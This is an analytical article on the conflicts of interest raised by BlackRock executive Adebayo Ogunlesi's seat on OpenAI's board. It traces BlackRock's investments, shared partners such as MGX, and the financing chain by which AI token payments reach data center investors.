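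However, BlackRock seems to think GIP will very probably meet the targets. The maximum payment of 5.2 million shares would have been worth about $5.6 billion at the end of 2025, and BlackRock valued the payment at $4.8 billion. If it expected to pay either the maximum or nothing, that value would imply about an 86% chance of payment. If it thought a smaller payment was possible, the implied chance would be higher. This ignores the link between fundraising and the share price, which could change the figure somewhat. So a single deal is unlikely to determine whether BlackRock makes the payment, though strong fundraising could still move the amount toward the maximum.

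The effect on the share price is also modest. The $10 billion fund in the earlier example pays its manager $150 million a year, which would add about 0.6% to BlackRock's 2025 revenue of $24.2 billion. If the share price rose in proportion, Ogunlesi's shares would gain about $12 million, which is three times his annual pay but less than 1% of what the shares are worth.

Of Ogunlesi's financial interests, carried interest depends most on a single tenant. If a long lease with OpenAI added $1 billion to the profits of a new GIP fund, a 20% profit share would increase the carried interest by $200 million. Kirkland & Ellis put the infrastructure team's portion of carried interest on future funds at about 60%, or $120 million in this example. If Ogunlesi were entitled to a tenth of that, a proportion chosen for illustration, he would receive $12 million. He might gain more from a similar lease in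 one of GIP's older funds, because GIP's owners and staff kept their carried interest in those funds when the firm was sold.

One lease could therefore bring him a sum that most people would find enormous but that is small next to his existing fortune. A general slump in AI spending would probably matter more to him, since it could hurt BlackRock's share price, GIP's fundraising and the profits of GIP's funds all at once. OpenAI is large enough to help cause such a slump. This kind of interest is hard to manage because a director can leave the room for a vote on one lease but can hardly do so whenever OpenAI's board discusses how much to build.

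### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI does not appear to have published all the criteria by which it counts Ogunlesi as independent. An older version of its structure web page said that independent directors did not hold equity in OpenAI. A director who worked for one of OpenAI's landlords or lenders could meet that requirement. It is unclear whether the same requirement has applied since the restructuring.

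OpenAI also does not seem to have said whether Ogunlesi sits on any board committees or whether it pays him. Committee membership matters because boards often ask a committee to examine a large financing before the full board votes.

OpenAI has a conflict of interest policy, and for years it stated in its tax returns that the public could inspect it. In January 2024, Wired reported that OpenAI had refused its request to see the policy and had said its practice had changed. That March, after a law firm finished reviewing Altman's brief removal, OpenAI announced, without giving details, that it had strengthened the policy. The rules may well be good, but outsiders cannot check whether they require a director to withdraw when his employer is on the other side of a deal, or only to declare the connection.

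The nonprofit's tax returns are public, and they list directors' pay, including pay from related companies. Ogunlesi joined the board in January 2025, so the 2025 return is the first to cover him. Large nonprofits commonly get an extension until the following November, so OpenAI may only just have filed it.

Even that return would probably not reveal a data center deal with GIP. The form covers the nonprofit's transactions with its directors and with companies they control, which generally means companies in which they or their families own more than 35%. Ogunlesi owns about 1% of BlackRock. OpenAI also usually signs its data center contracts through its for-profit side.

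OpenAI's listing documents should eventually be more useful. OpenAI submitted a draft in June 2026, but no public version appears to have come out by early December. US rules require a company to publish these documents at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The documents must describe the directors' pay and independence and list related-person transactions from the last three financial years. If OpenAI lists in 2027, they should cover all of Ogunlesi's time on the board up to then. OpenAI's lawyers would still have to judge whether he had a material interest in any deal with a GIP fund, so such a deal might not appear.

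In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of public information about the company. Among other things, it argued that several directors had conflicts of interest because they had outside business interests that could profit from OpenAI's success.

Taylor, the chair, is an obvious example because his startup, Sierra, sells AI agents to businesses and has used OpenAI's models to build them. Ogunlesi's job raises a similar concern about the firms that supply OpenAI. The collection is a useful guide to what the directors do elsewhere, but its publishers were campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring plans at the time, and an outside interest does not show that a director failed to declare it or acted on it. OpenAI does not appear to have answered the collection point by point.

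### Independent at one company and not at the other

BlackRock follows New York Stock Exchange rules, under which a director is independent only if the board finds that he or she has no material relationship with the company. Ogunlesi is not independent at BlackRock because he is an employee. If the same test were applied at OpenAI, the result would depend on whether BlackRock's dealings with OpenAI are large enough to be material.

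OpenAI does not have to follow the exchange's rules while it is private, but they show how strict a test of independence can be. Under them, a director automatically stops counting as independent if he or she works for another firm whose annual business with the company exceeds $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater. BlackRock cited the same limit when it classed two of its own directors as independent although their employers did business with it.

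Two percent of BlackRock's revenue is about $484 million, so OpenAI could pay BlackRock $400 million a year without Ogunlesi automatically losing the "independent" label, though OpenAI's board would still have to consider whether the relationship was material. Rent that OpenAI paid for a data center owned by a GIP fund might not count toward the limit, because most of that money belongs to the fund's investors and may never appear in BlackRock's revenue.

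OpenAI's label is still useful if it means that Ogunlesi is independent of Altman and the other managers he must supervise, but readers can learn little from it about his two roles.

### Recusals and board minutes

The most important missing fact is whether Ogunlesi has ever recused himself by withdrawing from the discussion or vote on a matter in which he had an interest. Neither company appears to have disclosed this publicly. Board minutes would normally record a recusal, but companies rarely publish them because they contain business secrets and legal advice.

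BlackRock disclosed only Ogunlesi's attendance at board meetings. The board met seven times in 2025, and every director except one, who had medical reasons, attended at least 75% of his or her meetings. Ogunlesi sits on no committees, so he must have attended at least six of the seven board meetings. The attendance figures don't show whether he stepped out whenever OpenAI came up or stayed and spoke. OpenAI does not publish attendance figures for its board.

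OpenAI could answer part of the question without releasing minutes by stating whether Ogunlesi takes part in decisions about deals with BlackRock, GIP or their funds, and whether he sees rival bidders' terms when GIP is competing for a contract. The second point matters because a director who abstains from a vote may still have seen those terms.

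## What deal records show about money between BlackRock and OpenAI

BlackRock's clients own a small part of OpenAI. On 31 March 2026, twenty days after the interview, OpenAI (2026) listed "affiliated funds of BlackRock" among the investors in its latest funding round. That investment is the most direct link between the two companies in the deal announcements. They are also linked through shared partners and suppliers, and some of those links involve far more money.

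### The round Ogunlesi asked about

OpenAI announced the first part of the round on 27 February. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), Amazon would invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. OpenAI expected financial investors to join later, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) put their contribution at about $10 billion by the end of March. The round nearly matched the $111 billion that OpenAI had just added to its forecast of how much cash it would burn. Ogunlesi asked Altman on stage what OpenAI was spending the money on, and a full answer would have included that forecast.

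When Ogunlesi interviewed Altman, OpenAI was still raising money from financial firms, and funds run by Ogunlesi's employer, BlackRock, would soon invest. It is unclear whether those funds had already agreed to do so. Friar confirmed on 24 March that OpenAI was seeking the extra money. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) named five firms that would lead this part of the round, including the Abu Dhabi investor MGX and the fund manager T. Rowe Price. A week later OpenAI closed the round at $122 billion, with a valuation of $852 billion including the new money.

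OpenAI called the $122 billion "committed capital", but Amazon would pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Without that money, the round came to $87 billion. OpenAI has since put off its listing until 2027, so unless it has reached the milestone, Amazon probably hasn't paid the $35 billion.

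### How much BlackRock's funds may own

OpenAI did not disclose which BlackRock funds invested or how much they put in. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank account for $110 billion of the round, and individuals invested over $3 billion through their banks, which leaves less than $9 billion for everyone else. OpenAI named 25 other institutions, so an even split would be about $360 million each, or 0.04% of the company. BlackRock was not among the firms that led the round, which probably invested more than the rest. A few hundred million dollars is therefore a reasonable guess for BlackRock's funds, though they could have invested much more.

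A stake of that size would hardly matter to BlackRock, which managed $15.3 trillion in June 2026 according to Morningstar's *BlackRock Inc*, and it would matter even less to Ogunlesi. If the funds invested $360 million, the stake doubled in value, and BlackRock kept a fifth of the profit, as a private fund manager might, BlackRock would earn $72 million. Ogunlesi owns 1.16% of BlackRock, so his part would be about $800,000 before tax, which is tiny next to the value of his shares.

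GIP's funds probably didn't buy the OpenAI shares, since a young company that spends more cash than it brings in is a poor fit for an infrastructure fund. BlackRock also runs mutual funds and private funds that can buy shares in unlisted companies. If a US mutual fund bought the shares, its regular public list of holdings should include them, but private funds publish no such list. OpenAI's listing documents may not identify the buyers either, because the naming requirement applies to shareholders who own more than 5% of the company, a stake worth over $42 billion at the March valuation.

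It is also unclear whether BlackRock's funds owned any OpenAI shares before 2026.

BlackRock's clients almost certainly own more of OpenAI through Microsoft than directly. Equibles' *BlackRock, Inc*, a compilation of regulatory filings, shows that BlackRock held 593 million Microsoft shares on 31 March, about 8% of the company. Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI at the restructuring. The new shares in this round would have reduced that to about 23%, worth about $196 billion. Eight percent of that stake is nearly $16 billion, more than BlackRock's funds could have bought directly in March. Any large index-fund manager has similar exposure, and BlackRock would have it even if Ogunlesi had never joined OpenAI's board.

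### Whether Ogunlesi influenced the purchase

The sequence of events does not show that Ogunlesi influenced the investment. BlackRock's competitors Fidelity and T. Rowe Price invested in the same round, and neither had an executive on OpenAI's board. BlackRock's fund managers could have bought for the same reasons as those firms.

The price also counts against favoritism. Subtracting the $122 billion of new money from the final valuation gives $730 billion, the figure OpenAI announced with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in February. So BlackRock's funds seem to have paid a price that three much larger buyers had already accepted. Investors can also negotiate other terms, such as a right to see financial information or protection if the company later sells shares at a lower price, but OpenAI published no such terms for BlackRock.

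Ogunlesi could still have helped in other ways. Investors often want more of a popular company's shares than it is offering, and a friendly director might recommend one of them. He could also have passed on what he heard in OpenAI's boardroom. There is no evidence that he did either. He runs a different part of BlackRock from the teams that usually buy shares in technology companies, so they may never have consulted him. However, he sits on the committee of executives that helps run the whole firm.

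A company usually announces a deal after everyone has signed. The announcement names the investors, but not who first suggested the deal, what the two sides disagreed about, or which directors were present when the board approved it.

### Talks about buying more

OpenAI sought funding again in the autumn, and BlackRock featured more prominently in the reports this time. On 5 October, Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* that OpenAI wanted BlackRock and a group of United Arab Emirates funds to anchor a $30 billion round by making the first large commitments. The Emirati funds, including MGX, might provide as much as $10 billion. A lead investor usually negotiates the price, but OpenAI had none and presented a valuation of $1.4 trillion as fixed. OpenAI and BlackRock declined to comment.

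Some investors objected to the valuation. By 25 October OpenAI had cut it to $1.25 trillion, with Emirati investors and the investment firm Coatue leading the round, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. BlackRock now appeared only as one of the firms OpenAI had talked to. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, summarized a report that OpenAI received the first $11 billion on 6 November. The report's sources did not name the investors.

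OpenAI has had trouble raising the rest. On 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had lowered its target to $20 billion and given investors more time. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a financial adviser who told the newspaper there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. BlackRock's funds are existing investors, but it is unclear whether anyone pressed them or whether they bought more shares.

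If BlackRock did negotiate, Ogunlesi was in a more awkward position in October than in March, because OpenAI had set the October price itself and needed buyers, whereas three outside companies had already agreed to the March price. As an OpenAI director, he would want the round to fill at a high valuation, but as a BlackRock executive, he would want its clients to pay less, or to stay out if the price was too high. The difference was substantial, since the same money bought 12% more shares after the cut. A director with duties to both sides would normally withdraw from such a decision.

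### MGX and the AI Infrastructure Partnership

BlackRock and OpenAI also share business partners. In September 2024, BlackRock, GIP, MGX and Microsoft set up an investment group, now called the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), to buy and build data centers and their power supply. Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, joined in March 2025, and the Singaporean state investor Temasek has also invested. The founders wanted to raise $30 billion from investors and borrow enough to bring the total to as much as $100 billion.

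Most of BlackRock's partners in the group own part of OpenAI:

| AIP participant | Stake in OpenAI | Other dealings with OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MGX | Yes; co-led the March round | Helps fund Stargate; also owns parts of Anthropic and xAI |
| Microsoft | Yes; roughly 27% at the restructuring | Sells it cloud computing |
| Nvidia | Yes; agreed to invest $30 billion in February | Sells it chips |
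| Temasek | Yes; took part in the March round | None disclosed in the March announcement |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | None known | Competes with it |

MGX is the most important partner for the dual role because it has invested in OpenAI and also joined AIP and GIP in buying all of Aligned Data Centers, an American company. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a senior member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, and Stanciuc reported that it had raised close to $50 billion in 2026. The three buyers acquired Aligned from funds run by the Australian firm Macquarie and their co-investors, announcing the purchase in October 2025 and completing it in 2026. Telecompaper's *AIP, MGX and BlackRock's GIP complete Aligned Data Centers acquisition* put Aligned's value at about $40 billion. Aligned has 51 campuses and over 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, probably counting sites not yet built. A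 large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.

GIP therefore owns data centers jointly with MGX, an OpenAI shareholder. The purchase did not by itself move any money between GIP and OpenAI. But it gives Ogunlesi, who runs GIP, a reason to stay on good terms with MGX, because GIP relies on MGX for purchases of a size that few investors can help it make. He has the same reason when he and OpenAI's other directors consider an offer from MGX.

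While OpenAI was seeking money from Emirati funds in October, it was negotiating for more computing capacity from the Emirates, according to a CNBC source cited by Dina. BlackRock may have had no part in that deal. If OpenAI's policy covers only contracts with BlackRock, GIP and their funds, Ogunlesi could freely discuss a deal that didn't involve them.

xAI's membership creates a different problem. An investment group that builds data centers has good reason to find out how much compute AI companies will need, and where. Ogunlesi could hear about a rival's plans through AIP and about OpenAI's plans through its board, and he would have to keep each secret from the other. It is unclear how much xAI tells its partners. Still, having a direct competitor in the group makes it unlikely that BlackRock intended AIP to serve OpenAI in particular.

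### Leases, power contracts and loans

A lease with a GIP company could easily be a larger financial tie than the share purchase. Deutscher, citing The Information, put OpenAI's commitments to buy chips and data center capacity at more than $665 billion. This is less than half of the $1.4 trillion in press reports around the time of the interview, perhaps because it leaves out plans that OpenAI has not yet signed. If GIP's companies received 1% of the $665 billion, that would be about $6.7 billion, or roughly 18 times the even-split estimate of what BlackRock's funds invested in March.

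In its March announcement, OpenAI named Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google as its cloud providers, and Oracle, SoftBank and "SBE" (presumably the SoftBank-backed developer SB Energy) as its data center partners. None of these is a GIP company.

However, a cloud provider may rent a building, fill it with chips and sell the computing to OpenAI. OpenAI's models could therefore run in a building owned by Aligned or CyrusOne without OpenAI having a contract with either company. GIP and the investment firm KKR bought CyrusOne, a data center company, in 2022. It is unclear whether GIP earns money from OpenAI through such an arrangement, and a list of OpenAI's main suppliers would not show it.

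Payments for electricity are even harder to trace. GIP's utilities sell power to everyone in their areas, so a new data center on one of their networks would increase sales whoever the tenant was, which would be a weak tie to OpenAI. A long contract to supply power for an OpenAI site would be a much stronger tie, because GIP's income would depend on that site staying busy.

OpenAI named 11 banks that backed its credit line of about $4.7 billion, from which it had not yet borrowed. BlackRock, which is not a bank, was not among them. It does lend through HPS, its private credit business, and a private lender may lend to the owner of a data center instead of to the AI company that uses it. Such a loan would not appear in an announcement about OpenAI's own borrowing.

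### Nvidia's financing plan and OpenAI's rivals

Five months after the summit, BlackRock joined a much larger plan to finance AI. Lindholm (2026) reported on 11 August 2026, in *Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs, KKR to mobilize over $500bn*, that the six firms would use new "financing platforms" to turn Nvidia's computing equipment into something large investors could put money into. An even split would be more than $83 billion per firm. "Mobilize" can cover clients' money and loans that the firms only hope to arrange, so the $500 billion is better read as an ambition than as money already raised.

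OpenAI runs mostly on Nvidia's chips, so it may well benefit from the plan, but any competitor that uses them may benefit too. Five other financial firms also have the same interest in the plan as BlackRock. The plan is therefore weak evidence of a special relationship between BlackRock and OpenAI.

BlackRock's holdings of listed shares are weaker evidence still, despite their size. At the end of March it held $336 billion of shares in Nvidia, $220 billion in Microsoft and $153 billion in Amazon, according to Equibles. All three invest in OpenAI and sell to it. BlackRock also held $97 billion in Meta and at least $129 billion in Google's parent, Alphabet (the figure covers only one of its two listed share classes). Both develop competing models. Morningstar reports that about two-thirds of BlackRock's long-term assets are in passive funds, which buy whatever is in an index, so BlackRock did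 not pick most of these companies for their prospects.

A purchase of unlisted shares is more revealing, because no index requires it. BlackRock's funds have bought such shares in at least one of OpenAI's closest rivals. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named funds affiliated with BlackRock among the investors in its $13 billion funding round. It did not disclose how much they invested, and neither did OpenAI six months later. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so BlackRock's index funds will have to buy its shares as the main indexes add them.

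BlackRock's clients would therefore benefit if the AI industry as a whole prospered, whether or not OpenAI beat its competitors. This weakens any motive BlackRock might have to favor OpenAI. It also gives OpenAI a reason to care what Ogunlesi tells his colleagues, since some of them manage money invested in Anthropic.

### How unusual the ties are

The table below grades each tie by how directly it connects the two companies. A tie is strong if money passes between BlackRock's funds and OpenAI, moderate if the companies share a partner, and weak if both simply gain from the growth of AI.

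| Tie | Amount | Date | Source | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlackRock's funds invest in OpenAI | Undisclosed; less than $9 billion | 31 March 2026 | OpenAI | Strong, but probably small |
| BlackRock discusses investing more | Undisclosed | October 2026 | Stanciuc; Dina | Strong if it invested, which is unconfirmed |
| GIP, AIP and MGX buy Aligned | About $40 billion | Completed in 2026 | Telecompaper | Moderate |
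| BlackRock and MGX run AIP with Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion | Since 2024 | Stanciuc | Moderate |
| BlackRock joins Nvidia's financing plan | Over $500 billion among six firms | 11 August 2026 | Lindholm | Weak |
| BlackRock holds shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon | About $709 billion | 31 March 2026 | Equibles | Weak |

The strongest financial tie between BlackRock and OpenAI probably involves the least money, and the largest sums have the least to do with OpenAI in particular. Adding the amounts together would make the relationship look enormous, but the total would not be a useful measure of it.

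Several other investors have far more money at stake in OpenAI and also sell to it. Amazon is the clearest case. In November 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $38 billion of Amazon's cloud services, and when Amazon invested in February, OpenAI promised to buy another $100 billion over eight years, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI raises $110B at $730B valuation, expands AWS and Nvidia partnerships* (2026) reported. If both companies keep their promises, OpenAI will pay Amazon about $2.76 for every dollar Amazon invests.

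Nvidia has a similar arrangement. It agreed to invest $30 billion, and OpenAI announced at the same time that it would use five gigawatts of computing capacity on Nvidia's systems. SoftBank invested $30 billion and is also one of OpenAI's data center partners. These deals are much closer than BlackRock's investment to the "circular financing" that Lessin asked Friar about at Davos. As far as the announcement shows, BlackRock's funds bought shares like dozens of other financial investors, and OpenAI did not promise to buy anything from BlackRock in return. Amazon's commitment is about 140 times the even-split estimate for BlackRock.

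Money could still move between BlackRock's clients and OpenAI indirectly. The clients might help pay for Nvidia's chips under the August plan, Nvidia might invest part of its earnings in OpenAI, and OpenAI might rent the chips. Each step is plausible, but the announcements do not show that any money went through all three.

In June 2026 Ogunlesi, one of BlackRock's most senior executives, sat on OpenAI's board, while no executive of Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank or Microsoft did, even though BlackRock's funds had almost certainly invested much less than any of those companies. Microsoft once had a board observer but gave up that seat in July 2024. OpenAI appointed Ogunlesi fourteen months before the March investment, so he did not get his seat in exchange for it.

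## How customers' payments for AI reach infrastructure investors

GIP's data centers need tenants who can keep paying rent. AI companies and the cloud firms that serve them must get that money from customers, or from investors who expect customers to pay later. No public evidence shows that OpenAI pays rent to a GIP company.

A data center tenant normally pays a fixed rent for space and power capacity, whether its computers are busy or idle. Metered pricing for AI customers matters to an infrastructure investor because it affects whether the tenant can keep paying that rent. When an AI developer bills by the token, its revenue rises with its costs as customers use more compute. A flat-fee subscriber who doubles his use raises the developer's costs but pays nothing extra. The drawback of metered pricing is that income falls as soon as customers cut back, whereas a subscription continues until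 the customer cancels.

### From a token bill to a pension fund

When a business pays OpenAI for tokens, the money can pass through several hands:

1. OpenAI collects the payment. It spends part of it on staff, research and free users, and much of the rest on compute.
2. A cloud company such as Oracle or CoreWeave, which owns the chips, charges OpenAI for computing.
3. The owner of the building charges the cloud company rent, often under a lease of 15 years or so.
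4. The building owner's lenders collect interest and repayments out of the rent.
5. An infrastructure fund that owns the building keeps what is left. After the manager's fees, it goes to pension funds and the fund's other investors.

Some chains are shorter, as when OpenAI leased a campus directly from a SoftBank company in August, which Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. Others end at a large technology company that can pay the rent from its other businesses. The Irish Times' *Blackstone Reit to buy Amazon data centres in $5bn deal* (2026) describes a property fund buying 13 "powered shells", which are buildings with an electricity supply but no chips. Amazon's cloud and retail profits make this about as safe as this kind of investment gets.

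The research firm Bernstein estimates that OpenAI's agreements with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon typically run for five to eight years, according to 杨's (2026) summary in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. OpenAI's smaller deal with the cloud company TensorWave, for 457 megawatts, lasts six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). A building that takes 15 years to pay for itself will outlast all of these contracts, so either the cloud company or the building's owner is betting that someone will still want the space after they end.

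The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind the customer. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic has signed several such contracts and had to describe them when it went public. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by a small tracking site, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, though Anthropic can leave some of them if the supplier seriously fails to deliver. For most of OpenAI's contracts, the site found no disclosed cancellation terms.

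### A one-gigawatt example

As an example in round numbers, a site that draws one gigawatt might have a $15 billion loan at 8% interest, repaid in equal yearly payments over 15 years. Each payment would be about $1.75 billion. The formula is P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where P is the amount borrowed, r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years.

| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
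| Buildings and power equipment | $15 billion, repaid over 15 years at 8% | $1.75 billion |
| Chips and other computing equipment | $30 billion, repaid over 5 years at 8% | $7.5 billion |
| Electricity | One gigawatt all year at $70 per megawatt-hour | $0.6 billion |
| Staff, repairs and insurance | A guess | $0.4 billion |
| Total | | $10.3 billion |

The two large figures are close to those Faber gave on CNBC for the site in Saline, Michigan, which is planned to be somewhat larger than a gigawatt. Buildings may cost less elsewhere. 新浪财经's *OpenAI加大云服务支出至7000亿美元 斥资300亿美元* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia could cost more than $30 billion, or more than $9 billion per gigawatt. That estimate almost certainly excludes the chips.

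The total also roughly matches what OpenAI has agreed to pay. *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足* (鲍 and 张) reports that OpenAI's contracts with Oracle are worth about $300 billion and cover six gigawatts, and Bernstein gives the same dollar amount. If the $300 billion pays for all six gigawatts, the price per gigawatt is $10 billion a year over five years, or a little over $6 billion a year over eight.

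Of each dollar the site must earn, 73 cents pays for chips, 17 cents for the building and its power equipment, and 10 cents for running costs. An infrastructure fund that owns only the building therefore depends on a business in which most of the money goes to others, and on that business continuing to buy new chips. On these assumptions the chips last five years, so someone must decide that AI still justifies spending another $30 billion in the sixth year of the lease, and again in the eleventh.

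If tokens sell for an average of $2 per million, the developer must sell about 5.1 quadrillion a year, or 14 trillion a day, to cover the $10.3 billion. Those sales would leave nothing to pay its researchers. At nine cents per million, the price Friar gave for GPT-5 mini, it would have to sell 22 times as many. The lower price might still be workable, because a site can produce far more tokens with a small model than with a large one, but the developer would have to find buyers for all those tokens.

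### Who loses if usage falls by 30%

Suppose the developer is just breaking even on the site when customers cut their use by 30%. Its revenue falls from $10.3 billion to $7.2 billion. Under a take-or-pay contract its bill barely changes, so it is short by $3.1 billion a year, and its shareholders bear the loss first. As long as the developer has cash or can raise more, the cloud company, the lenders and the fund all receive what they expected.

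If the developer runs out of money and can pass on only what its customers pay, the cloud company is the next to lose money. After $1.0 billion of running costs and $1.75 billion of rent, it has $4.4 billion left for chips that cost $7.5 billion a year. It will probably keep paying the rent for as long as it can, because without the building it earns nothing. The loss therefore falls on the cloud company's owners and the lenders who financed the chips.

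The fund can lose money if the cloud company also fails, or if a new tenant pays less after the lease ends. How much it loses depends on how much it has borrowed. In the transcript accompanying BlackRock's *Larry Fink Joins Leaders at the Energy and Innovation Summit in pa*, from July 2025, Fink said that AIP would probably need another $100 billion of debt on top of its investors' $30 billion. With a similar mix, the fund would put $3 billion into the $15 billion building and borrow $12 billion. If the lenders charge 7%, they collect $1.32 billion of the rent each year, leaving about $430 million for the fund, a return of nearly 12% a year before fees.

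A 25% cut in rent would wipe out that $430 million. A 30% cut would also leave the lenders short by about $90 million a year. So the fund is well protected from a modest fall in usage, but a fairly small cut in rent would eliminate its whole income.

This order of losses depends on contract terms that the companies have not published. If OpenAI can cancel at short notice, the cloud company would lose money almost as soon as OpenAI did. If a rich parent company guarantees the lease, the fund might lose nothing even if its tenant fails. A fund could also own some of the chips, in which case it would take losses much sooner.

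### How far AI resembles a utility

Altman's comparison fits the physical side of the business fairly well. Electricity companies and AI developers both have to arrange expensive capacity years before customers use it, and capacity that sits idle for an hour is an hour's income lost. Both serve customers who use the product for all sorts of purposes. Both can charge by use. But what has made utilities attractive to infrastructure investors is mostly how the law treats them:

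| | Regulated electric utility | AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | Usually a legal monopoly over the wires in its area | Several close rivals, plus free models |
| Prices | A regulator approves them, aiming to cover reasonable costs | Competition sets them, and the price of a given ability falls quickly |
| Duty to serve | Must supply customers in its area | Can refuse customers or cap their use |
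| Demand | Fairly steady, since few people can do without power | Growing very fast, with no assurance that it will continue |
| Life of main equipment | Often 30 years or more | About five years for chips |

US regulators typically let a utility collect its running costs, plus the yearly wear on its equipment, plus an approved return on the money it has invested. If customers use less power, the utility can ask to charge more for each unit. For the site in the example, a regulator who wanted to make up for a 30% fall in usage would raise the price by 43%, from $2 per million tokens to about $2.86. The owners and lenders would be whole again, at the customers' expense. (Real regulators can refuse, particularly if they think the utility built too much.)

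A developer that raised its prices by 43% because business was bad would lose more customers. OpenAI has cut its prices, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for the company's recovery this year. Customers also switch because AI models differ, whereas electricity is the same whoever generates it. An early tester of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 recommended a rival's model for coding, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

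Within the power industry, a closer comparison is the merchant generator, which builds power plants and sells electricity at market prices, without a return approved by regulators. Several American merchant generators, including Mirant, NRG and Calpine, borrowed heavily to build gas plants around 2000 and went bankrupt between 2003 and 2005, after supply overtook demand. People still wanted electricity, and most of the plants kept running under new owners or with less debt. These bankruptcies weaken the argument that AI data centers are safe investments because the world will need AI.

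Developers can grow much faster than utilities and keep the profits if they succeed. Little of that gain reaches a fund that collects a fixed rent. In the example, if token revenue doubled, the building would still earn $1.75 billion a year until the lease came up for renewal. The fund's income is therefore more like a utility's than OpenAI's is, but it depends on a tenant's promise to pay instead of a regulator.

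### What OpenAI earns and what it plans to spend

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50% from the second quarter and almost triple the figure a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. The $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay, the loss was about $13.5 billion.

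OpenAI's growth then stalled. Forlini reported that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target. Annualized revenue is an estimate of a year's income based on a recent period. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explains that OpenAI combines the income from its active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use over a year. The metered part of the $50 billion is therefore a forecast, which could prove too high if customers who pay by the token use fewer tokens than projected.

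At the costs in the worked example, $50 billion a year would pay for fewer than five one-gigawatt sites, with nothing left for staff or research. OpenAI plans to use many more.

Estimates of OpenAI's plans vary because some count forecast spending and others count signed contracts. In February OpenAI told investors it was targeting about $600 billion for compute by 2030. By July its forecast was reported to be $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A July presentation put compute and infrastructure together at $856 billion, though some of the increase may come from the wider definition (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

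Signed contracts are the better guide to what OpenAI owes. AIStockWire puts their total face value at $730.4 billion, which includes some upper limits that OpenAI may never reach. For example, OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave is worth up to $22.4 billion, but Bernstein points out that CoreWeave isn't guaranteed that much. Bernstein expects OpenAI's disclosed contracts to cost it $614 billion through 2030 and the yearly bill to peak at $184 billion in 2031, assuming everything gets built on time. OpenAI generally starts paying when a supplier delivers the capacity, so delays and cancellations would reduce the bill.

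That peak is nearly four times OpenAI's current annualized revenue. OpenAI told potential partners in July that it expected revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or 77% a year. The suppliers are building for that almost tenfold increase. OpenAI has recently grown faster than 77% a year, and two flat months don't rule out its doing so again.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, and a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three more years at that rate. It expects to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, far less than the $856 billion it plans to spend on compute and infrastructure. Customers' payments account for part of the difference. Partners account for the rest, Stan explains, because they finance much of the construction and OpenAI pays them back over time. Infrastructure investors provide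 some of that financing, which in effect funds OpenAI through the years between building a data center and filling it with customers.

### Stargate and the Texas expansion

Stargate began in January 2025 as a plan for up to $500 billion of data centers with 10 gigawatts of capacity. Its first site, in Abilene, Texas, had two buildings fully running by March 2026. Most of the six gigawatts OpenAI has contracted from Oracle was still under development in September. In Georgia, OpenAI has arranged for the local utility to supply 3.2 gigawatts in stages between 2028 and 2032. The largest project is in Ohio, with SB Energy and Nvidia. *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026) puts that project at eight gigawatts. Deutscher's August figure of ten gigawatts seems to be for the same campus.

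Constantin also reports considerable turnover among the people running OpenAI's infrastructure. Sachin Katti, who was in charge of it, handed over to Uday Ruddarraju in October. The head of data centers and three people who had worked on Stargate left earlier in the year.

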